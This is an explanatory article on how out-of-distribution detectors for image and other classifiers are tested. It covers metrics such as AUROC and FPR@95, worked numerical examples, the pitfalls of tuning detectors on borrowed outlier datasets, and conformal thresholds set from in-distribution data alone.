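# Validating out-of-distribution detectors: test data, its cost and its pitfalls

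## What an out-of-distribution detector is and how it is tested

An out-of-distribution detector is a rule, attached to a machine-learning model, that flags inputs unlike the ones the model's designers trained it for. For example, a postcode reader classifies a picture of a handwritten digit as one of the ten digits, and a detector can send a picture of anything else to a human clerk. Inputs from the population the designers had in mind are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Engineers attach these detectors to medical image classifiers, the vision systems of self-driving cars and language models because such systems produce an output for almost any input, sensible or not.

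Testing a detector requires some ID inputs, some OOD inputs and a yes-or-no label for each. The dataset an input belongs to usually determines its label, whereas people often had to make the model's training labels one at a time. Whether the test measures what its users want to know is harder to establish and depends mostly on where the OOD inputs come from.

### Why classifiers lack a "none of the above"

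Rudner and Toner (2024) explain the problem with the postcode reader in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The network scores each of the ten digits and converts the scores into probabilities that must add up to one. If a squashed insect lies on the page, the probabilities still add up to one, and some digit still gets the highest probability.

Adding an eleventh class to a digit classifier for everything that isn't a digit is difficult because that class would need training examples too, and nobody has a collection that represents insects, coffee stains, foreign alphabets and everything else that might appear on an envelope. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) similarly argue that retraining on OOD images is intractable because the possible examples are unlimited.

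Outlier Exposure is a training method that shows the network real outlier images and pushes it towards equal probabilities for all classes on them. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that it was close to perfect on small benchmarks built around CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, but struggled on larger ones. They attribute much of the early success to overlap between the outliers used in training and the OOD images used in testing.

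An out-of-distribution detector keeps a classifier's known classes unchanged and adds a score $s(x)$ that measures how unusual the input $x$ looks. It flags the input when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The classifier handles accepted inputs as before, while flagged inputs go to a person or trigger a cautious fallback.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

Semantic shift is a change from the training data in what an input shows, such as a new class of object. An image of an apple is semantically shifted for a classifier whose classes include airplane and truck but not apple. Covariate shift is a change in how the input looks or was recorded, with the same classes present. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Under covariate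 shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same.

Testers have to decide whether a covariate-shifted input counts as OOD, and they don't all decide the same way. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, treats such inputs as ID because a classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog. A safety engineer may instead start, as Hodge and colleagues do, from the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the safety claims for a system hold. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside that domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but may still be OOD for the model if there were too few training images for the model to learn it. Flagging the rare sign is then a false alarm if the tester's criterion is the domain,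 but correct if the criterion is the model's competence. Readers therefore need to know which criterion a benchmark uses before they can interpret its error rates.

OOD inputs also vary in difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the known classes, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a small photograph of a bottle is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), has near-OOD sets with only semantic shift and far-OOD sets that add an obvious covariate shift. A good far-OOD result therefore doesn't show whether the detector responded to the new content or the new appearance.

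For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to separate near-OOD from far-OOD sets by meaning, so they sorted the sets by how well existing detectors did on them. This is practical, but it makes near-OOD sets harder by definition on ImageNet.

### Two simple scores

The simplest score in common use needs nothing beyond the classifier's own output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability. For each class $c$ the network's last layer produces a number $z_c$, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the score is low when the largest probability is high:

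$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},\qquad s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_c p_c$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and an image produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3. The largest probability is therefore 54.6/58.3, or 0.94, and the score is one minus that, or 0.06. Another image produces the logits 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. Its largest probability is only 0.44 and its score is 0.56, so it looks far more unusual than the first.

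Softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence because the exponential turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received an average probability of 91%. The probability still has some use as a detector score, because a score only has to rank inputs, and real digits tended to receive even higher probabilities than the noise.

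The other basic score ignores the output probabilities and works one step earlier. Just before the last layer, the network represents each input as a list of numbers $f(x)$, its feature vector. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far this vector lies from those of the training data, as follows:

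1. Run the training inputs through the network and average the feature vectors of each class, which gives a mean $\mu_c$ per class.
2. Compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. It records how widely the features spread around their class means, and in which directions.
3. For a new input, compute the distance to every class mean, scaled by that spread, and keep the smallest.

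$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that high values mean familiar inputs. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales the distance. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 and the class mean is zero, an input two units away along the first feature scores $2^2/4 = 1$, while an input two units away along the second scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$. Both inputs are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but a two-unit deviation is common in the first feature and very rare in the second.

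Some detectors work in feature space because class probabilities depend on which side of a boundary an input falls. A bizarre input far on the cat side of the boundary between cats and dogs gets a probability near one for cat, even though its feature vector may be nowhere near that of any actual cat. Lee and colleagues tested feature-space detection with a CIFAR-10 network, using photographs of house numbers as the OOD set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the maximum softmax probability detected 32.5% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 54.5%. Making small adjustments to each input and combining distances from several layers of the network raised the Mahalanobis detection rate to 96.4%.

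### How the test runs

The tester scores ID items that were not used in training, then uses those scores alone to set a threshold at which the detector accepts a chosen share of the items, by convention 95%. Next, the tester scores the OOD set and counts how many of its items the detector accepts. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, would also allow testers to set the threshold using a separate OOD set that is kept out of the final test. They insist on using the same threshold for every OOD set in the test, because a deployed system has only one.

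Each item in this procedure needs a membership label that marks it as ID or OOD. The underlying model learns from more detailed task annotation, such as a class name, a box around each pedestrian or an outline traced pixel by pixel, which can cost far more. The test itself doesn't require task annotation, although a detector that uses the Mahalanobis score needs class names for the training data to compute the class means.

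Testers can often label items as in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) without looking at them. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their digit classifier against handwritten characters from other alphabets and letters in printed typefaces, and they labelled each item by the dataset it came from. A label that covers a whole dataset or recording because of where it came from is a provenance label. It takes almost no work to produce, but it can be wrong for individual items. Places365, a collection of scene photographs, serves as a far-OOD set for CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues had to drop 1,305 of its images because their content overlapped with the known classes. ID content inside a set labelled OOD is called contamination. If 5% of an OOD set is contaminated, a flawless detector will accept that 5%, and the tester will record a 5% miss rate.

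### The metrics, worked by hand

Nearly every OOD test uses the same four quantities. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. FPR@95 is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input, with ties counted as half.

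Here are invented scores for ten ID and ten OOD inputs, where a higher score means a more unusual input.

| Set | Scores in rising order |
|---|---|
| ID | 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 24, 36, 38, 47, 66 |
| OOD | 18, 35, 44, 52, 58, 63, 71, 79, 86, 93 |

With ten ID inputs, the detector cannot accept exactly 95% of them, so this example uses 90%. The threshold is 47 because nine of the ten ID scores are 47 or lower. One ID input (66) lies above it, so the false alarm rate is 10%. Three OOD inputs (18, 35 and 44) lie below it, so the miss rate, which is also the detector's "FPR@90", is 30%.

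For AUROC, pair every OOD input with every ID input and count the pairs in which the OOD input has the higher score.

| OOD score | 18 | 35 | 44 | 52 | 58 | 63 | 71 | 79 | 86 | 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID scores below it | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The counts add up to 85 out of 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A detector that guesses at random would get 0.5. Its FPR@95 would be 95%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs would also accept 95% of out-of-distribution inputs. An FPR@95 of 60% is therefore much better than chance but still far from good.

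The choice of test data can greatly change a detector's AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on *Wall Street Journal* text and used its softmax score to detect text from other sources. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for blog posts, which are closer to newspaper prose. The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of detection scores. On the near-OOD sets for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.55 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.76 for the older, simpler softmax score.

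The name FPR@95 is easy to misread. "FPR" stands for false positive rate, and Liang and colleagues define ID inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepted as ID. That is a miss, whereas most readers will take a false positive to be a false alarm. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on detectors for graph data, uses the name for the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the invented scores, the detector must flag every input scoring 35 or more to catch nine of the ten OOD inputs. It then also flags four ID inputs, so this second quantity, measured at 90%, is 40%.

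Some definitions are inconsistent. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, names OOD as the positive class and then measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that rate would be 5% for every detector, so the benchmark presumably means the miss rate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, spells out both conventions, which is safer. AUROC doesn't depend on the convention, because swapping the positive class and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

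### What the metrics leave out

None of these numbers depends on how common OOD inputs are in use, and the value of a flag depends on it heavily. Take a detector that catches 80% of OOD inputs at a 5% false alarm rate, an operating point that *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) uses as one of its standard measures. Suppose 1% of inputs in deployment are OOD. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 80 of them. The other 9,900 are ID and it flags 5% of those, which is 495. Only 80 of the 575 flags are correct, about 14%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false alarm rate, then

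$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a}$$

On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD items, 94% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at 1% prevalence, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. Some authors also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on prevalence, but on the prevalence the tester chose for the test set. The graph survey therefore reports the figure separately for each prevalence.

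Another limitation of AUROC, the subject of the paper by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, is that it depends only on the order of the scores, not on how they are spread around any threshold one might use. Two detectors can both reach a perfect AUROC even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other leaves so narrow a gap that a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors. The ten-item example shows this on a small scale. Thresholds of 47 and 65 accept the same nine ID inputs and give the same 10% false alarm rate, but the threshold of 65 misses six OOD inputs instead of three.

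They also show the effect on real detectors. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, ODIN, Liang and colleagues' refinement of the softmax score, missed 51% of the house numbers at the threshold that gives 5% false alarms. Its AUROC was 0.90, which many readers would call excellent.

To address this, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the false alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and so rewards a wide gap between the scores of normal and out-of-distribution inputs. Their diagnosis of the problem is more convincing than this remedy. They acknowledge that stretching or squeezing the scale of the scores changes the AUTC, even if the detector, with its threshold moved to match, flags exactly the same inputs. Their simpler advice, to report both error rates at a threshold fixed in advance, avoids this drawback. *OOD-RL-Bench*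 (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, also supports them. For some kinds of anomaly, a detector's scores separated clean from anomalous inputs well but were slow to cross its calibrated threshold.

### The half of the test that nobody can sample

The false alarm rate and the miss rate look like mirror images, and as arithmetic they are. As estimates they have very different standing.

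ID data comes from a definite population, such as the envelopes that pass through a sorting office, so a tester can estimate the detector's false alarm rate by random sampling. If the detector flags 50 of 1,000 fresh items drawn at random, the estimated rate is 5%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. A larger sample narrows the margin. The estimate can still be wrong if the tester samples the wrong envelopes or the mail later changes.

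Nobody can draw a random sample from "everything that is not a digit", because there is no list of such things and no agreed frequency for each kind. The tester therefore picks a stand-in, usually another dataset, and measures the miss rate on that. Adding items from the same stand-in makes the figure more precise but doesn't extend it to other kinds of input. At the 5% false alarm threshold, ODIN missed 4% of images from TinyImageNet (small photographs of objects), 11% of those from LSUN (scenes) and 51% of the house numbers. The average miss rate for the same detector is 22% with the house numbers included and 8% without them.

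In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) let a learning algorithm draw as many ID samples as it likes but don't let it observe the OOD distribution until the test. They prove that without further assumptions no algorithm can succeed for every pair of ID and OOD distributions, even if the two never overlap, because any finite set of ID samples fits infinitely many such pairs and a rule that works for one pair fails on another. This strengthens an earlier result in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* by Fang, Li and Liu (2024), who proved several impossibility theorems but noted that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

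Garov and Chaudhuri show that an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID samples alone if a gap of some minimum width separates the two. They think it plausible that practical detectors work because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties of this sort. But if a benchmark's OOD inputs are far from the ID data, a low miss rate on them is no evidence of how well the detector catches unknown inputs that are closer.

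## CIFAR-10: testing and tuning with other datasets as stand-ins for the unknown

The easiest stand-in for unknown inputs to obtain is a dataset already collected for another purpose. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with turning existing datasets into tests for it. Earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers had often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. Pairs of public datasets then became the usual way to test detectors on small images. Researchers soon began to tune their detectors on the same pairs as well, and this tuning causes most of the problems.

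### Pairing datasets that already exist

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on the training photographs and used test photographs as the ID examples. As OOD examples, they used pictures from SUN, a collection covering 397 kinds of scene, and images of random noise. They used the same two OOD sources for CIFAR-100, which has the same format but 100 classes. They also tested a classifier of handwritten digits on five OOD sets. The detector was always the maximum softmax probability.

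| Classifier trained on | OOD set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scene photographs | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scene photographs | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 |
| Handwritten digits | Characters from other alphabets | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 0.85 |
| Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs in black and white | 0.95 |
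| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Uniform noise | 0.99 |

The membership labels require no manual labelling, because they are all provenance labels that a script can assign as it loads the datasets. The labels for noise are certain to be correct, but a few of the scene photographs may be mislabelled, since a picture of a harbour may well contain a ship, which is one of CIFAR-10's classes.

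The results don't follow an obvious order of difficulty. The CIFAR-100 classifier separated noise less well than real scenes, and the digit classifier did better on photographs than on Gaussian noise, although one might expect noise to be the easiest to reject.

The paper also describes the ID images inconsistently, in one place as all the test images and in another as only those the classifier got right. ID images make up 33% of the CIFAR-10 test against scenes but 27% of the CIFAR-100 test against scenes. Both datasets have 10,000 test images, so the shares should match if every image counted. The CIFAR-100 classifier got 21% of its test images wrong and the CIFAR-10 classifier 5%, which suggests that Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the misclassified images. Those images tend to have low softmax probabilities, so they are the most likely to cause false alarms. Leaving them out makes the detector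 look better than it would in deployment, where an engineer can't exclude them because nobody knows in advance which inputs the classifier will get wrong.

### ODIN and the choice of its settings

The softmax score has no settings apart from its threshold. ODIN has two more. Liang and colleagues divide the logits $z_c$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax function, and they shift every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

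$$S(x;T)=\max_c\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}},\qquad \tilde{x}=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(-\nabla_x\log S(x;T)\big)$$

The detector then scores the shifted image $\tilde{x}$. With a large $T$, the ranking of images depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average of the others. The pixel shift helps because it tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images.

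Liang and colleagues tried 210 combinations of settings, pairing ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 with 21 shift sizes from 0 to 0.004. For each OOD dataset, they held out 1,000 images, picked the combination with the lowest miss rate on those, and tested it on the remaining images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the miss rate on cropped TinyImageNet images fell from 34.7% for the plain softmax score to 4.3%.

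Tuning on 1,000 held-out images keeps the settings from fitting accidents of the test images. But the held-out images and the test images still come from the same collection. They were cropped or resized in the same way, which can leave traces in the pixels, and they share whatever else makes that collection easy to tell from CIFAR-10. The search can therefore find settings that suit TinyImageNet in particular, and those settings will also score well on the TinyImageNet test images. In use, a detector meets outliers from sources that nobody picked. To measure how well it detects those, the tuning set and the test set have to come from different sources as well as contain different images.

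In an appendix, Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on one OOD dataset, tested it on the others, and concluded that the choice of tuning set "appears to be unimportant". That seems too strong, although it holds for six of their seven tuning sets, two of them noise. With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the search arrived at the same settings for all six, so the miss rates were identical. For the seventh set, cropped scenes from LSUN, it chose a shift size of zero. ODIN missed 8.1% of the cropped LSUN images when tuned on that set and 13.8% when tuned on any other. But the settings from cropped LSUN nearly doubled the miss rate on resized TinyImageNet, from 7.5% to 14.9%.

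Their hardest test used only CIFAR-100, split at random into 80 classes to train on and 20 to treat as unknown. This test also needed no extra labelling, because each image's class already determined whether it counted as known or unknown. On three networks, ODIN missed between 78% and 81% of the images from the unknown classes, although its settings had been fitted to those same classes. The plain softmax score missed 80% to 84%. With one of these networks, the DenseNet, ODIN missed only 23% of cropped TinyImageNet images. For that network, tuning lowered the miss rate on the 20 unknown classes by about three points, while using TinyImageNet as the stand-in instead lowered it by 58.

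### Generalized ODIN: tuning without outliers

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) aimed to tune detectors without any OOD images. They argued that no sample can cover all possible outliers, so whichever one a researcher picks can bias the detector.

They choose the shift size by looking only at ID validation images, without their class names, and taking the value that raises the total score the most:

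$$\varepsilon^{*}=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{in}}^{\text{val}}}S(\tilde{x})$$

They try just six values. They rely on Liang and colleagues' observation that the shift raises scores more for ID images than for OOD images, so a value that raises ID scores a lot should separate the two. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't check it, and the ID data wouldn't show whether a value raised OOD scores just as much.

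The network replaces the temperature setting $T$, which is the same for all images, with a divisor $g(x)$ that it learns to compute for each image. The logit for class $c$ becomes $h_c(x)/g(x)$. The design encourages $g(x)$ to behave like the probability that the image is ID, and $h_c(x)$ like the probability that it is both ID and a member of class $c$. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this behaviour, and rely on experiments to show that it tends to occur. The detector uses the largest $h_c(x)$ as its score and ignores the divisor.

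The table gives miss rates (FPR@95) for detectors using DenseNet. "ODIN, ID only" is ODIN with the temperature fixed at 1,000 and the shift size chosen by the formula above.

| ID set | OOD set | ODIN tuned on the OOD set | ODIN, ID only | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 3.8% | 40.8% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
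| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 58.8% | 36.0% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with tuning having inflated ODIN's results, but they don't show by how much, because the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with other effects of unknown size. In two of the CIFAR-100 rows, ODIN does better without OOD tuning. Tuning a detector on the source of the test outliers shouldn't make it worse at spotting them, so something else must differ too. Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from the Mahalanobis paper by Lee and colleagues, who had trained their own networks. Hsu and colleagues also searched much larger pixel shifts than the original search did.

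The same caution applies to the Mahalanobis score, whose layer weights Lee and colleagues also fitted to each OOD dataset. Without that fitting, its miss rate on house numbers hardly changed for CIFAR-10 (9.2% against 9.4%) but rose from 17.5% to 56.7% for CIFAR-100.

Generalized ODIN beat the tuned version of ODIN in all six rows, so good results on these benchmarks don't require OOD tuning data. However, it needs a classifier with the new structure, whereas ODIN works on a finished one. On CIFAR-100, the DenseNet's classification accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.9% with the new structure.

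Outliers still influenced the method's design, because Hsu and colleagues compared three forms of $h_c$ on their eight OOD test sets and then featured the most robust one. Choosing a design by its test results is a kind of tuning, done by the researcher instead of a search program. The effect is probably small with three candidates, but it accumulates when a whole field compares methods on the same few datasets for years.

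A harder test in the same paper shows that the small benchmarks may reveal little. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, a collection of larger images, and tested it on photographs of the other 172. Generalized ODIN reached an AUROC of 0.70, below the plain softmax score's 0.75. When the images of the unknown classes were quick line drawings instead of photographs, Generalized ODIN reached 0.97.

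### OD-test: a third dataset for the final measurement

Another remedy keeps outliers in the tuning but forbids the tester to use the same kind again. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, call their version OD-test. It works as follows:

1. Take one dataset as ID and train the underlying model on its training images.
2. Take a second dataset as the tuning outliers. Choose the detector's settings and its threshold so that it best separates these from held-out ID images.
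3. Take a third dataset as the test outliers. Measure the detector's accuracy on these and on fresh ID images, giving both groups equal weight.
4. Repeat with every permitted combination of datasets and average the accuracies.

The collection included handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, printed letters, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL-10, whose photographs are 96 by 96 pixels. Two kinds of noise served as further outliers. This gave 46 pairs for an ordinary two-dataset test and 308 triplets for OD-test. The detectors included the softmax score, ODIN, distances from the nearest training images, networks that reconstruct the input, ensembles of classifiers and a model that estimates the probability of an image pixel by pixel. Shafaei and colleagues ran more than 10,000 experiments.

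The simplest method, which gave the clearest result, trains an ordinary network to tell the ID dataset from the tuning outliers, treating "OOD" as just another class. The network was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but it had learned only the difference between those two. Its average accuracy on a third dataset was 68%, where guessing gives 50%. Since ID and OOD images count equally, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 64%. If the network still accepted nearly all ID images, it was missing nearly two thirds of the new outliers.

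The other methods also did worse with a third dataset. In general, the two-dataset test overstated performance most for methods with more freedom to fit the tuning outliers. ODIN was the best detector for the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%. One of the oldest methods, comparing raw pixels with the nearest training images, matched or beat the neural methods on simple small images but fell towards chance on complex ones. The ResNet networks classified images more accurately than the older VGG design, but the softmax score and ODIN both detected outliers better with VGG.

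These accuracies can't be compared with the AUROC figures from other papers, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. OD-test chooses the threshold using the tuning outliers, and a poor threshold lowers the accuracy. That is a fair penalty for a detector meant for deployment. But choosing the threshold this way also lets the tuning outliers influence the false alarm rate, which an engineer could have set from ID images alone.

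The averages may even overstate performance somewhat. Shafaei and colleagues say that tuning and test outliers should ideally have nothing in common. But their total of 308 triplets is possible only if they allowed every ordered pair of the remaining outlier sets for each ID dataset. Some runs must therefore have tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, or tuned on one kind of noise and tested on the other.

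### Tuning on classes held out of training

OD-test averages over many tuning sets, but an engineer has to pick one. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several recent detectors on different OOD sets from the OpenOOD benchmark and found that the miss rates varied enough to change which detector did best. Anyone who picks a detector from a benchmark's ranking therefore also relies on the benchmark's choice of tuning set.

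OpenOOD prescribes TinyImageNet images for tuning CIFAR detectors. TinyImageNet is also one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD test sets for CIFAR-10, so half of the near-OOD average comes from the same source as the tuning images. OpenOOD therefore partly keeps the practice that OD-test was meant to replace.

The method that Mondal and colleagues propose makes its own outliers from the training data:

1. Pick some classes at random and remove them. For CIFAR-10 the number removed ranges from one to five.
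2. Train a new network on the classes that remain. To this network, images from the removed classes are unknown.
3. Repeat with other random choices. On CIFAR-10 there are ten for each number of removed classes, and so 50 splits in total.
4. Search for the detector settings that work best on average over the networks, and pick the number of removed classes by a further check on newly drawn samples.
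5. Use those settings with the original network, which has learned all ten classes.

In symbols, for a given number of removed classes, the search minimises

$$\ell(\phi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}L\big(d_\phi;\,f_i,\,D^{\text{in}}_{ij},\,D^{\text{out}}_{ij}\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the settings of the detector $d_\phi$, $f_i$ is the network trained on the $i$-th split, and $D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$ and $D^{\text{out}}_{ij}$ are samples from its kept and removed classes. The loss $L$ in the experiments is the negative of the AUROC. Averaging keeps one lucky or unlucky split from deciding the settings.

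The experiments cover five detectors. KNN measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space, and the other four clip, delete or reshape parts of the feature vector before computing a score. KNN, ReAct and ASH have one setting each, VRA has three and PLF has seven. The table compares tuning on real OOD images from TinyImageNet, as OpenOOD does, with tuning on held-out classes. All figures are AUROCs for CIFAR-10.

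| Detector | Near-OOD, real outliers | Near-OOD, held-out classes | Far-OOD, real outliers | Far-OOD, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.807 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.930 | 0.928 |
| VRA | 0.889 | 0.874 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| PLF | 0.897 | 0.868 | 0.927 | 0.906 |

Mondal and colleagues ran the same comparison for CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet, which makes 20 comparisons on near-OOD sets and 20 on far-OOD sets. Tuning on held-out classes gave better results in 12 of the near-OOD comparisons but only four of the far-OOD ones. On ImageNet it did worse in every far-OOD comparison, by up to 3.4 points. Many of the gaps are tiny, and some are smaller than the variation between training runs. The pattern is still plausible, because the same people collected the held-out and remaining classes in the same way,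 so the two look much alike. That makes held-out classes good stand-ins for near-OOD inputs but less good ones for anything else.

The paper reports no "appreciable performance loss" overall. That is fair for the detectors with a single setting, but PLF lost three points on the CIFAR-10 near-OOD sets. Some of that loss may be due to an inflated score from tuning on OpenOOD's images, given where those images come from.

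A poor tuning set also lowered performance most for the detectors with more settings. Mondal and colleagues tried random noise as the tuning outliers, which is even easier to obtain than a borrowed dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and handwritten digits as the test outliers, PLF had an AUROC of 0.52 when tuned on noise, barely above chance, and 0.79 when tuned on held-out classes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, VRA had an AUROC of 0.72 when tuned on noise and 0.86 when tuned on held-out classes, while KNN had 0.90 with either tuning set. A detector with few settings is therefore the safer choice for an engineer who has no good tuning data.

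Mondal and colleagues describe noise images as the only earlier attempt to do without a chosen tuning set, but Hsu and colleagues had picked their pixel shift from ID images six years before. The held-out-class method is more general, since it can tune any detector with adjustable settings, but it requires training many copies of a network. Mondal and colleagues report that each experiment took about half an hour on a workstation, and they concede that the method would be computationally demanding for large language models or for networks that label every pixel.

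### What in-distribution data can settle by itself

The threshold is the one setting that never needs outliers. A small correction turns the usual rule for placing it, which is to accept 95% of held-out ID images, into a guarantee. The tool is the conformal p-value. Take $n$ ID images that played no part in training or tuning, called the calibration set, and compute their scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. For a new input $x$, count how many of them look at least as unusual:

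$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector flags the input when $p(x)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen false alarm rate. If the input is ID, the detector flags it with probability at most $\alpha$.

To prove this, we rank the new ID score together with the $n$ calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new input from the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places. The detector flags the input only when its score is in the top $\alpha(n+1)$ places, rounded down, which has probability at most $\alpha$. Ties between scores can only make flags rarer.

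If the ten calibration scores are 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 24, 36, 38, 47 and 66, a new input that scores 52 has one calibration score above it, so its p-value is 2/11, or 0.18. An input that scores 71 has none above it, so its p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. That is the lowest p-value possible with ten calibration images, however strange the input, so a detector that flags p-values of 0.05 or less would never flag anything. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 calibration images. With 999, the detector flags an input if at most 49 calibration scores equal or exceed its score.

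The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, so the false alarm rate with any one set will be slightly off target. With 999 independently drawn images and a target of 5%, the true rate will usually lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%. More ID images narrow this range, and they need no task annotation.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration images and the new input would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. One of several ways to violate it is to calibrate on training images. A network is usually more confident about images it has already learned from, so their scores are too low. The threshold is then too low as well, and new ID images set off too many alarms.

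Tuning on the calibration images breaks the assumption more subtly. Hsu and colleagues describe choosing the pixel shift on an ID validation set and then using that set's scores in their metrics. With six candidate values, the distortion is probably negligible, but the strict guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also fails if the population changes. For example, if a new camera produces blurrier pictures, the guarantee doesn't cover them, even if the tester still counts them as ID.

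The proof doesn't require the score to be useful. A detector could ignore the image and draw a random number as its score. Its p-values would still satisfy the guarantee, but at a 5% false alarm rate it would miss 95% of OOD images. You can't use a calibration set to distinguish this detector from an excellent one, because the two differ only on inputs that the set doesn't contain.

Held-out classes have the same problem. They come from the ID dataset, but treating them as outliers means assuming that real unknowns will resemble them. A miss rate measured on them is specific to those classes and to networks trained without them. It applies to line drawings or house numbers only to the extent that those images resemble the held-out classes.

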